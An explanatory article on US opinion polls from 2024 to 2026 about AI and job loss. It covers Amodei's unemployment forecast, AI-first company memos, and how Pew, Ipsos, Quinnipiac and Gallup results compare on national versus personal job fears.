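# US opinion polls on AI and job loss in 2025

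## Amodei's warning and the company memos of spring 2025

In 2025 several large polling organizations asked Americans whether artificial intelligence (AI) would lead to job losses. Most adults expected or feared losses across the country, but most workers did not think their own jobs would disappear. The technology was still new to many respondents. ChatGPT, which introduced the general public to software that could write text and computer code on request, came out in late 2022. By 2025 some companies were reorganizing office work around such systems.

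In spring 2025, the chief executives of several well-known companies told their staff to try AI before asking to hire more people. Then, on 28 May, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, gave figures for how severe he thought job losses from AI could be. Pollsters had already finished two of the year's main polls by then, so those results were not a response to his warning.

### The forecast

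In an interview reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The jobs at risk included those in technology, finance, law and consulting. The US unemployment rate was 4.2% in July 2025, according to OODA Loop's report on a Reuters poll. Amodei's range was therefore more than double that rate at the low end and nearly five times as high at the top.

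Amodei hedged his forecast by saying what AI "could" do. Axios paraphrased the main figures and printed no calculation behind them. The closest thing to a direct quotation is a scenario he described in which medicine cures cancer, the economy grows by 10% a year and "20% of people don't have jobs". Morris (2025), in *Anthropic CEO warns AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs*, reported the time frame the same day as "within five years", without the lower bound.

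Axios described how the losses might happen. AI companies would keep improving their models until they matched people at more and more tasks. Employers would notice the savings and stop opening new positions, then stop filling vacancies, and finally replace existing staff with AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks by themselves. Anthropic's own research at the time found people using AI mainly to help them do a job, but Amodei expected the shift towards AI doing the job itself to take "as little as a couple of years or less". Axios listed recent cuts at Microsoft (6,000 workers), Walmart (1,500 corporate jobs) and the security firm CrowdStrike (500), but quoted only CrowdStrike as citing AI.

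Amodei said he was speaking up because the makers of AI have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". He wanted governments and other AI companies to stop "sugar-coating" the risk and start preparing. He admitted that it was strange to warn people about his own product, which he had promoted on stage that same day, and that critics would call the warning hype. One remedy he suggested was a "token tax", named after the small chunks of text that language models process. Each time an AI company earned money from someone using its model, perhaps 3% of that revenue would go to the government for redistribution. He noted that this was not in his own economic interest.

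Axios described the public as paying little attention, and Amodei agreed: "I don't think this is on people's radar." Neither cited a survey, and one that was already available fits their description only in part. Pew Research Center's *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* (2025) had found that about half of workers were worried about AI in the workplace. But only 26% had heard or read a lot about it, according to the trend figures in Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 178* (2025). In the same Axios article, Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, predicted that the subject would be a major issue in the 2028 presidential campaign.

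### Three memos

Axios mentioned that its own managers had to explain why AI would not be doing a job before they could fill it. Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, had already set much the same rule in an AI-first memo. In such memos, chief executives tell staff to use AI before hiring people or asking for more resources. Lütke sent his to employees in March 2025 and posted it on X on 7 April (The American Bazaar, 2025), explaining that someone was leaking it.

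Lütke called "reflexive" use of AI a baseline expectation. He wrote that before asking for more headcount, "teams must demonstrate why they cannot get what they want done using AI". Shopify would add questions about AI use to its performance reviews, and the rules applied to executives too. Employees were welcome to try opting out, but he did not think that would work. He announced no layoffs, but the headcount rule put pressure on future hiring.

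On 28 April, Luis von Ahn, chief executive of the language-learning company Duolingo, posted on LinkedIn an email he had just sent to all employees (Braun, 2025, *Duolingo's CEO outlined his plan to become an 'AI-first' company*). In the extract that Willison (2025) reproduced, von Ahn compared AI to the company's earlier bet on mobile phones and argued that writing enough lessons by hand would take decades. He then listed some "constructive constraints". Duolingo would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle, whereas Lütke had named nobody who would lose work. Duolingo would also look for AI use when hiring, evaluate it in performance reviews, and grant new headcount only to a team that "cannot automate more of their work".

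Customers attacked the plan on Duolingo's TikTok and Instagram accounts, and on 22 May, six days before Amodei's warning, von Ahn softened it. "I do not see AI as replacing what our employees do," he wrote in a post, adding that the company was hiring as fast as before (Ivanova, 2025, *Duolingo CEO walks back AI-first comments*). The post did not retract the line about contractors. In August he conceded that he "did not give enough context" and said that Duolingo had never laid off a full-time employee (Coacci, 2025, *Duolingo CEO admits his controversial AI memo 'did not give enough context'*). He also maintained that the objections had come from outsiders, although *'Continuing to Hire'* (Davis, 2025) had described weeks of pushback from inside the company as well. By April 2026 Duolingo had stopped counting AI use in performance reviews, according to *'I'm not going to force you'* (Munis,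 2026).

Amazon's memo came after the warning, on 17 June 2025. Andy Jassy, the chief executive, told employees by email that some of the company's existing work would take "fewer people" in future, while other kinds of work would take more (Fortune, 2025). Overall, he expected the corporate workforce to shrink over the next few years (Chapman, 2025). Lütke and von Ahn had set conditions for adding staff, whereas Jassy told existing staff that there would probably be fewer of them, though he too was making a prediction and not announcing cuts.

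### How to read the polls, and when pollsters took them

A poll's fieldwork dates, the days on which people answered the questions, can fall months before publication. Pew surveyed 5,273 workers between 7 and 13 October 2024 and published the results on 25 February 2025. Marist Poll's *AI Use, September 2025* (2025) reports interviews from July.

The best polls use a probability-based panel, a standing group of respondents recruited by random sampling, usually of home addresses, so that the results can represent all adults. Opt-in samples are cheaper and consist of people who volunteer online, often in return for rewards. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* compared both kinds with government statistics and other official benchmarks. The probability-based panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. The opt-in samples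 also understated the share of adults who had worked for pay in the previous week by 12 points, an error that matters for polls about jobs.

Even a good panel has a margin of sampling error, the range within which a result would usually vary because the pollster asked only a sample. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American association of pollsters, gives the example of a 58% result with a margin of 3 points, which means that the true figure is probably between 55% and 61%. Pollsters usually calculate the range so that it contains the true figure 95 times out of 100. The margin is larger for subgroups. In a poll of 1,000 adults with a 3-point margin, a result for 200 of them has a margin of 6.9 points. The margin does not cover errors from badly worded questions, and it does not apply to opt-in samples.

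A net figure adds together the percentages for several answers. If 25% of people are "very concerned" and 40% are "somewhat concerned", the headline figure may be 65% "concerned", even though most of that group chose the milder answer. Pollsters publish the exact questions and all the answers in a document called the topline, where readers can see the separate percentages.

The most important wording choice in polls about AI and work is whose job the question is about. National questions ask what AI will do to jobs across the country, while personal ones ask about the respondent's own job, prospects or household. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) included both kinds in one survey, and the answers differed so much that its headline reported the contrast. That survey ran from 3 to 7 April, according to *Poll* (2025), from the local news site FingerLakes1. Ipsos'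 *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) gives the fieldwork dates for the large August poll.

| Date | Event or fieldwork | Position relative to the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 7–13 October 2024 | Pew Research Center surveys 5,273 workers | Seven months before |
| March 2025 | Lütke sends the Shopify memo to staff (public on 7 April) | Two months before |
| 3–7 April 2025 | Quinnipiac University surveys 1,562 adults | Seven weeks before |
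| 28 April 2025 | Von Ahn publishes the Duolingo memo (softened on 22 May) | One month before |
| **28 May 2025** | **Axios publishes Amodei's warning** | |
| 17 June 2025 | Jassy sends the Amazon memo | Three weeks after |
| 17–21 July 2025 | Marist Poll surveys 1,542 adults | Seven weeks after |
| 13–18 August 2025 | Ipsos surveys 4,446 adults for Reuters | Eleven weeks after |
| 2–8 September 2025 | Pew Research Center surveys 8,750 adults | Three months after |

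Pew's best-known survey of workers, though published in 2025, therefore predates the warning and all three memos. Quinnipiac finished interviewing on the day Lütke made his memo public. Any worry those two polls recorded had other causes. The three later polls could reflect a reaction to Amodei or Jassy, but their dates alone don't prove it.

### What became of the forecast

Amodei's account of the risk shifted several times in 2026. In a January essay he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that could leave behind a lasting underclass of unemployed or very poorly paid people. In May he sounded more hopeful, according to Lichtenberg's *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (2026). He invoked the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. If AI does 90% of a job, he argued,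 people will concentrate on the remaining 10% and produce perhaps ten times as much. He also cautioned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and that workers and markets need time to adjust, which weakens the argument. Lichtenberg wrote that either a real change of mind or the political damage from the old message could explain the new tone. By June Amodei was arguing that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and calling for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

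Amodei's head of economics at Anthropic, Peter McCrory, found no material rise in US unemployment due to AI in a July 2026 essay, summarized in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*. The unemployment rate was 4.2% in June 2026, the same as in July 2025. It had not risen faster among workers in jobs full of tasks that people use Anthropic's model, Claude, to automate than among workers in less exposed jobs. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within another year. The fastest version of Amodei's forecast, 10% unemployment after one year, has thus failed, while the five-year version runs until May 2030.

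McCrory did notice weaker hiring of young people in exposed occupations. Unemployment rates by occupation can miss some of this, because a graduate who has never held a job has no previous occupation to be counted under. Payroll records measure hiring more directly. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, tracked 3.5 to 5 million employees a month in records from the payroll company ADP. They also found no widespread displacement. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment in their sample grew by about 6% overall and about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

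Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). This gap had been 15% in July 2025. It arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

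This resembles the first stage of the process Axios described, in which employers stop opening entry-level positions. It is far smaller than the loss of half of those positions, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require, and exposed and unexposed jobs were already diverging in some respects before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the study, traces most of that difference to education, health care and public administration.

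## Surveys asking what AI will do to jobs in the country

Most Americans expected AI to harm employment more than payroll records had shown by mid-2026. In national surveys between 2023 and 2026, majorities of 56% to almost 80% predicted that AI would reduce the number of jobs or job opportunities in the country. The size of the majority depended partly on the question's wording and the answer choices.

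### The Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025

Ipsos surveyed 4,446 adults for Reuters between 13 and 18 August 2025, using a probability-based panel. The margin of sampling error was 1.5 points. The survey asked "How concerned are you about the following when it comes to" AI and listed four possible effects, including "AI putting too many people out of work permanently" (Ipsos, 2025). On that effect, 30% were very concerned, 41% somewhat concerned, 20% not very concerned and 8% not at all concerned. The 71% in Ipsos's news release combines the very concerned with the larger group who were somewhat concerned.

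Respondents used the same scale to rate four worries unrelated to AI, so the eight can be ranked.

| Worry | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned | Democrats (net) | Republicans (net) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security being unreliable or unavailable | 46% | 78% | 89% | 72% |
| Rivals using AI to cause political chaos | 41% | 77% | 85% | 78% |
| A recession | 36% | 73% | 91% | 58% |
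| **AI putting too many people out of work permanently** | **30%** | **71%** | **78%** | **70%** |
| AI companions replacing in-person relationships | 33% | 66% | 68% | 69% |
| The electricity that AI requires | 28% | 61% | 69% | 55% |
| Unauthorized immigration | 33% | 60% | 39% | 85% |
| The stock market | 19% | 58% | 70% | 53% |

Permanent job loss from AI ranks fourth by the net figure but sixth by the share of people who were very concerned, slightly behind AI companions and immigration. Social Security ranks first on both measures, and the share who were very concerned about it is one and a half times the share for AI and jobs.

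Among independents, 67% were concerned about permanent job loss. The eight-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is larger than chance would usually produce in groups of about 1,350 and 1,400 people, but the three-point gap between Republicans and independents could easily be due to chance. Both gaps are much smaller than the parties' 33-point gap on a recession and 46-point gap on immigration, so fear of AI-driven unemployment had not become strongly partisan by August 2025.

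Ipsos named a harm and asked people how much it concerned them. Pollsters can use such questions to compare worries on the same scale, or to track one worry over time if they repeat the wording. But the answers are a poor guide to what people think will happen. Someone who gives mass unemployment a one-in-ten chance could reasonably be very concerned about it, while someone who thinks it certain but decades away might not be. The question doesn't specify how many people would be "too many people", and the word "permanently" means that someone who expects heavy but temporary layoffs has no obvious answer. The answers also don't show whether people feared for their own jobs.

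The scale also lacked a "don't know" option, and only 1% of respondents skipped the item. When Ipsos offered that option for eight statements about AI in the same survey, between 16% and 26% chose it for each statement. Some respondents who chose "somewhat concerned" about jobs may therefore have had no settled view.

Two months earlier, in June 2025, Pew found that 57% of adults rated AI's risks to society as high or very high. It asked about half the sample to give the main reason for their rating in their own words. Of the 1,515 people with a high rating who were asked, only 9% mentioned job loss (Pew Research Center 2025, topline), while 27% wrote that AI would erode human abilities and connections, 18% mentioned inaccurate information and 17% a loss of human control. Because Pew asked only for the main reason, people who also worried about jobs could easily have left them out. Still,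 few people raised job loss unprompted, although most expressed concern when Ipsos suggested it.

Ipsos also found that 61% agreed that the government should regulate AI "to ensure economic stability", while 17% disagreed and 21% did not know. Majorities of Democrats (69%), Republicans (62%) and independents (60%) agreed. On a second question, 70% opposed "placing fewer restrictions around how AI systems are developed and used", including 67% of Republicans, and 26% were in favor. That question had no "don't know" option, which may partly explain why its majority was larger. Neither question mentioned employment or any particular measure to protect workers, and people can want economic stability for reasons other than jobs.

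### The public and AI experts

Pew asked 5,410 adults whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years. 64% expected fewer jobs, 5% expected more, 14% said AI would not make much difference, and 16% were not sure. Pew published the results on 3 April 2025 but conducted the survey from 12 to 18 August 2024, nine months before Amodei's warning.

AI experts were much less pessimistic. Only 39% expected fewer jobs, 19% expected more, and a third thought AI would make little difference. According to *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), Pew drew these 1,013 people from a list of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, and surveyed only those who lived in the US and confirmed that they worked on AI. Pew did not weight the answers because no official statistics describe this group,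 so the results represent only the experts who replied. Their work on AI does not make them authorities on the labor market.

The experts were more hopeful than the public about AI in general. Of the experts, 56% expected it to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 17% of the public. For the economy, the figures were 69% and 21%. This may be partly because 76% of the experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected a positive effect on the country, so a sample of experts with more women would probably have been less optimistic.

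The gap does not arise because experts thought AI less capable. In the full report, Pew Research Center (2025) found that 51% of experts believed AI would already do a better job than people whose work is driving, compared with 19% of the public. Experts were also at least as likely as the public to predict losses in several occupations:

| Share expecting fewer jobs over 20 years | Public | AI experts |
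|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 73% | 73% |
| Journalists | 59% | 60% |
| Truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| Lawyers | 23% | 38% |
| Teachers | 43% | 31% |
| **All jobs in the US** | **64%** | **39%** |

Many experts who expected fewer cashiers evidently did not expect fewer jobs overall. They may have assumed that new work would replace the old, as Amodei did when he cited the Jevons paradox in 2026. Among the public, the share expecting fewer jobs overall was only nine percentage points lower than the share expecting fewer cashiers. Much of the disagreement between experts and the public therefore seems to be about whether the economy will create enough other work, which expertise in AI is of limited help in predicting.

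Pew also asked both groups how concerned they were about job loss, and 56% of the public and 25% of the experts were "extremely" or "very" concerned. A year later, 30% told Ipsos that they were "very concerned", but this does not mean that worry fell, because Pew's 56% combines two answers, including one stronger than any that Ipsos offered.

### The rise between 2024 and 2026

Pew repeated its question about the number of jobs from 22 to 28 June 2026, surveying 3,488 adults with a margin of error of 1.8 points, and 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs. The Reuters/Ipsos figure of 71% matches this only by coincidence, because that poll measured worry rather than expectations. The share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%, while the shares expecting little difference (10%) and unsure (14%) both fell.

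McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, break the change down by age:

| Share expecting fewer jobs | August 2024 | June 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 61% | 73% | +12 |
| Ages 30–49 | 66% | 74% | +8 |
| Ages 50–64 | 69% | 72% | +3 |
| Ages 65 and over | 58% | 63% | +5 |
| **All adults** | **64%** | **71%** | **+7** |

Young adults' views changed most. In 2024 they were eight percentage points less likely than people aged 50 to 64 to expect fewer jobs, but by 2026 the gap had disappeared. The oldest adults, most of whom have left the workforce, remained the least pessimistic.

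These figures don't show when the rise happened, because the topline from Pew Research Center (2026) lists results for this question only from August 2024 and June 2026. Opinion could have shifted before Amodei's warning, just after it or as late as spring 2026.

Quinnipiac asked whether advances in AI would probably reduce job opportunities, increase them or make little difference. In early April 2025, before Amodei's warning, 56% expected a decrease. In March 2026, 70% did, while 7% expected an increase and 18% not much difference (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Most of the eleven months or so between the surveys came after the warning, so the 14-point rise suggests that opinion shifted mainly after May 2025. The two surveys cannot show whether Amodei caused the shift, because Amazon's memo and months of news about AI fell within the same period.

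However, many Americans already expected job losses two years before the warning. *Three in Four Americans Believe AI Will Reduce Jobs* (Marken and Nicola) reported that 75% of respondents to a 2023 Gallup and Bentley University survey expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over ten years. By 2026 the figure was nearly eight in ten, according to Semafor, and Gallup (2026) described it as higher than in past years. Gallup's increase since 2023 is thus much smaller than Quinnipiac's over a single year.

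Gallup's 75% is also well above the 64% that Pew recorded a year later. The difference is probably due more to the answer options than to a fall in pessimism. In the 2023 survey, the answers "decrease", "increase" and "no effect" add up to 100%, so there was apparently no "not sure" category, whereas 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure. Among those who gave Pew a definite answer, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 77% in 2024 to 83% in 2026, so unsure people making up their minds does not fully explain Pew's rise.

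In the 2023 Gallup survey, 80% of adults without a bachelor's degree expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 68% of those with one. Amodei's warning, however, was about white-collar work, much of which requires a degree.

Reuters and Ipsos polled on AI and job loss again in June 2026 (The American Bazaar, *Over 50% Americans fear job loss over AI, new poll shows*, 2026). That question was about people's own households, so the result cannot be compared with the 71% of August 2025.

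### Concern about AI in general

Pew has tracked overall feelings about AI for longer. Since 2021 it has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. It asked this again soon after the warning.

| Fieldwork | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
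|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

Nearly all of the overall increase came between December 2022 and summer 2023, when ChatGPT was new. Pew's 2021 question was worded slightly differently and included a short definition of AI. The change in wording cannot explain the jump, because the result barely changed when Pew switched to the current wording in 2022.

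Pew began its June 2025 fieldwork on the 9th, twelve days after Amodei's warning. It found that 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, one point lower than in August 2024 and within the margin of error. This shows no sign that the warning alarmed the public, but because the question is about daily life, people could have become more afraid for jobs without changing their answer. Overall concern also hardly moved between 2023 and June 2025, although the share of adults who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 33% to 47%.

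Overall concern stayed flat, but among adults under 30 it rose from 39% in 2024 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell by nine points over the same two years. Young adults became more negative about AI in general while they also became more likely to expect job losses. The workers aged 22 to 25 in the ADP payroll study belong to this age group, but neither survey shows whether difficulty finding work changed their views.

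These figures depend partly on whether pollsters offer a middle answer. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with random samples and noted that many people choose a middle answer when it is offered. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys. In the March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, and 34% expected more good than harm.

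Party differences changed more than the overall figures. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in June 2025. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it. Republican concern had fallen by nine points since 2023, while Democratic concern had risen from 31% in 2021 and 46% in 2023. By June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited.

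Two Pew polls suggest that people's views of AI depended partly on who was in power. In August 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In March 2025, after President Trump took office, Pew asked a different question, about trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats expressed trust.

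### Readings from autumn 2026

*Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) reports that half of the 5,062 adults Pew surveyed between 28 September and 4 October 2026 were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy. The figure was 49% in July, when more people were very concerned about the cost of health care (69%), food and consumer goods (66%) and housing (64%) (Pew Research Center, 2026). In the Reuters/Ipsos poll a year earlier, AI was also a common worry but ranked below more familiar ones.

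The autumn survey also found that 48% were very concerned about people who want to work being unable to find jobs, the highest share since Pew began asking. This question does not mention AI, but unlike the question about fewer jobs, Pew asked it both before and after Amodei's warning. General worry about finding work barely changed over those months, from 41% in April 2025 to 42% in September 2025. It had risen from 31% to 40% during 2024, and it rose again in 2026.

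Another online poll, of more than 7,300 adults in October 2026, asked about jobs and economic growth separately. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the results as the percentage of positive answers minus the percentage of negative ones. The score was +10 for AI speeding up economic growth and −30.4 for AI creating more jobs. Amodei's May 2025 scenario also combined rapid growth with high unemployment.

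## Surveys asking workers about their own jobs

Workers were far less worried about their own jobs than about jobs nationwide. In polls from October 2024 to August 2026, no more than about a third said AI or technology would eliminate their job or limit their prospects. That share rose in several polls between 2025 and 2026.

### Pew's worker surveys

In October 2024, Pew Research Center asked 5,273 workers whether the use of AI in the workplace would lead to more or fewer job opportunities for them in the long run. Of these, 32% expected fewer, 6% expected more, 31% thought it would make little difference and 13% were not sure. The other 17% had not heard of AI in the workplace. Among those who had heard of it, 39% expected fewer opportunities.

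Pew's headline came from a different question, about how workers felt about the possible future use of AI in the workplace. Just over half (52%) were worried, 36% were hopeful, 33% overwhelmed and 29% excited. These figures add up to 150%, so many workers had more than one of these feelings. The 52% could include workers who were worried about colleagues, or about employers using AI to monitor staff, rather than about losing their own jobs.

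Workers with higher incomes were less pessimistic about their own prospects. Thirty-seven percent of lower-income workers expected fewer opportunities, compared with 33% of middle-income and 26% of upper-income workers. Workers with a postgraduate degree were also less pessimistic (24%), but those with only a bachelor's degree (35%) were about as pessimistic as those without one (33%).

Worry varied little by age, and about half or more of every age group was worried. Among workers under 30, 40% felt overwhelmed, compared with about 30% of older workers. Workers under 50 were more likely than older workers to be excited. Graduates were more likely than other workers to be worried (57% to 48%), but also more likely to have heard of AI at work (91% to 76%). That alone could account for the difference in worry, since in both groups the number of worried workers was about 63% of the number who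 had heard of AI at work.

Comparisons between workers who use AI and those who don't need similar caution. Of the workers who did at least some of their work with AI, 42% expected fewer opportunities for themselves, compared with 30% of non-users. But 21% of non-users had never heard of workplace AI, and excluding them raises the non-users' figure to about 38%, which removes most of the gap. Users differed more in their optimism, with 15% expecting more opportunities, three times the share among non-users.

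Pew repeated some of these questions between 2 and 8 September 2025, three months after Amodei's warning. The share of workers who had heard or read a lot about workplace AI had risen from 26% to 37%, and the share who did at least some of their work with it had risen from 16% to 21%. Among workers who were not using AI, 37% thought it could do at least some of their work, up from 31%. Each survey included about 5,000 workers, so all three increases are unlikely to be due to chance.

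Pew Research Center's published topline for that wave does not include the questions about worry or personal job opportunities. A note at the end mentions additional questions "previously released or held for future release", so Pew may have asked them again without publishing the answers there. The published results show that workers became more familiar with AI over those eleven months, but not whether they became more worried about it.

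### Gallup's question about obsolete jobs

Gallup has tracked workers' personal fears for longer. Since 2017, it has asked employed adults by telephone whether they are worried about various things "happening to you, personally, in the near future", including their job becoming obsolete because of technology. The question does not mention AI, and respondents can say only that they are worried or not worried.

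Gallup (2023) lists the share of workers worried about technology making their jobs obsolete as 13% in 2017, 15% in 2018, 17% in 2019, 15% in 2021 and 22% in 2023. The 2017 wording was slightly broader ("obsolete or unnecessary"). *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports 27% in 2026, up seven points in a year, which implies 20% in 2025. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, also gives 20% for 2025 in its Chinese-language report *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026).

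Only about 500 people answer this question each time, so some of these changes could be due to chance. The standard error of a percentage *p* from a random sample of *n* people is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 1.8 points for 20% of 500 workers and 2.0 points for 27% of 507 workers. The standard error of the change between the two years is the square root of the sum of the squares of these errors, or 2.7 points. Chance alone would produce a change of more than 1.96 times that, about 5.2 points, only one time in twenty.

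This overstates the precision of Gallup's results, because weighting the answers to match the population makes them less precise. For 507 workers, the formula gives a maximum margin of 4.4 points, but Gallup (2026) reports 6 points with weighting included, about 1.4 times as much. The stricter test below multiplies every threshold by that ratio and assumes 500 workers in 2021 and 2025.

| Change in share worried | Size in points | Threshold, simple sample | Threshold, with weighting | Larger than chance? |
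|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2023 (15% to 22%) | +7 | 4.8 | 6.6 | Yes |
| 2023 to 2025 (22% to 20%) | −2 | 5.1 | 7.0 | No |
| 2025 to 2026 (20% to 27%) | +7 | 5.2 | 7.2 | Borderline |
| 2023 to 2026 (22% to 27%) | +5 | 5.3 | 7.3 | No |
| **2021 to 2026 (15% to 27%)** | **+12** | **5.0** | **6.9** | **Yes** |

The increase since 2021 is therefore real, but Gallup's numbers alone leave its timing uncertain. The jump between 2021 and 2023, the period when ChatGPT appeared, passes both tests. The latest increase narrowly fails the stricter test, although other polls, described below, also recorded more personal fear in 2026. The 2025 reading was no higher than the 2023 one, even though it probably came about three months after Amodei's warning, since Gallup usually asks the question in August.

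The *State of the American Worker Survey* (2025), conducted for the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington think tank, did record a rise over that period. In August 2025, 26% of people in the workforce saw new technologies as a threat to their own career, up from 18% in September 2024. Most still saw them as an opportunity (57%, down from 62%). The rise may have begun before May 2025. The survey was also conducted online, and EIG calculated its margin of error as if the sample were random, so it is weaker evidence than its 1,512 respondents might suggest.

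College graduates account for much of the longer-term change in Gallup's figures. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* reports that the share of graduates who were worried rose from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2023, while the share among workers without a degree stayed at about 24%. By 2026 it was 29% among graduates and 25% among the rest, according to Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026). The graduates' 21-point rise is too large to be chance, though the four-point difference between the groups in 2026 could be. The rise is consistent with AI being better at writing text and code than at manual work.

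Age divided workers more sharply in 2026, when 34% of those aged 18 to 44 were worried, compared with 19% of those aged 45 and over. The younger group's share had risen eight points in a year and 24 points since 2017.

In 2023, about as many workers feared a layoff (20%) as feared that technology would make their jobs obsolete. In 2026, Sputnik reports, 24% feared a layoff, three points fewer than feared obsolescence, and 33% worried about losing benefits. Worry about layoffs peaked at 31% in August 2009, in the aftermath of the financial crisis.

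### How many workers expect to lose their jobs

In a separate series, Gallup asks employees how likely it is that technology will eliminate their job within five years. The share who thought this likely rose from 15% in 2025 to 18% in February 2026, according to LatestLY. WICPA's *Rising AI adoption spurs workforce changes, new survey finds* (2026) gives the sample as 23,717 employees. A sample that large has a simple margin of error of half a point, so if the 2025 survey was of similar size, the three-point rise is very unlikely to be due to chance.

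SAN's *Half of Americans are using AI at work* reported that the figure was higher, at 23%, among employees whose organization had adopted AI. Makridis's *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, which used four waves of Gallup data from 2023 to early 2026, found that people who used AI daily or several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear losing their job within five years as people who used it a few times a month or year. Since both groups used AI, awareness is a less likely explanation here than in Pew's comparison of users with non-users.

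Makridis did not find the same increase in anxiety among employees in well-managed workplaces. Good managers may reassure their staff, or well-run companies may be less likely to use AI to cut jobs.

### The household question of June 2026

The highest figure for worry about job loss in one's own household comes from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults that ended on 8 June 2026. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* reported that 53% worried AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, 37% did not worry about this at all, and 10% were unsure or did not answer. The margin of error was 2 points.

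The 53% includes people worried about someone else's job, such as a retired person worried about a spouse or a parent worried about an adult child at home, so it does not show that half of workers feared for their own jobs. Asking about a household would raise the figure even if personal fear were no higher than in other polls. For example, if 30% of workers feared for their own jobs and couples' fears were unrelated, 51% of two-earner couples would include at least one worried person. Fears within a couple are probably related, which would lower that number, but people can also worry about a partner who is not worried.

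Democrats were more worried than Republicans, by 61% to 47%. This 14-point gap is wider than the eight-point gap in August 2025, but the questions differed, so the increase is not evidence that the parties had moved apart. Education is unlikely to explain the gap. Although Reuters noted that Democrats attract more college graduates, worry was fairly even across education levels, as it was across age and gender.

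Companies announced a series of AI-related job cuts in the weeks before the poll. The software firm Intuit, for example, told staff in May that it would lay off 17% of its workforce. The household question has no earlier results for comparison, so the poll cannot show whether such news increased the fear.

### Asking the same people about the country and themselves

In Quinnipiac's April 2025 survey, 56% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, while 21% of employed adults were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Six percent were very concerned and 15% somewhat concerned, according to WBBJ's *National poll finds Americans have mixed feelings*.

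When Quinnipiac repeated the survey in March 2026, the national figure had risen to 70%. Among employed adults, 30% were very or somewhat concerned about their own job, according to eWeek's *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good*. That nine-point rise is well beyond chance, given that Quinnipiac interviewed 800 employed people in 2026 and a little under 1,000 in 2025. The gap between the national and personal answers grew from 35 to 40 points, but a change that small could be chance.

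Ipsos found an even wider gap in June 2026, in a survey of 1,533 people in the labor force for Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive policy group. In the *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), 67% chose the statement that AI would make workers' experience worse "by eliminating jobs" and increasing pressure on them, while 30% thought AI would improve it. Yet only 6% of those with a job thought AI would replace it. Another 34% expected AI to improve their job, and 34% expected no effect.

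| Poll | About the country or workers in general | About oneself | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, August and October 2024 | 64% expect fewer jobs | 32% expect fewer opportunities | 32 |
| Quinnipiac, April 2025 | 56% expect fewer opportunities | 21% concerned about own job | 35 |
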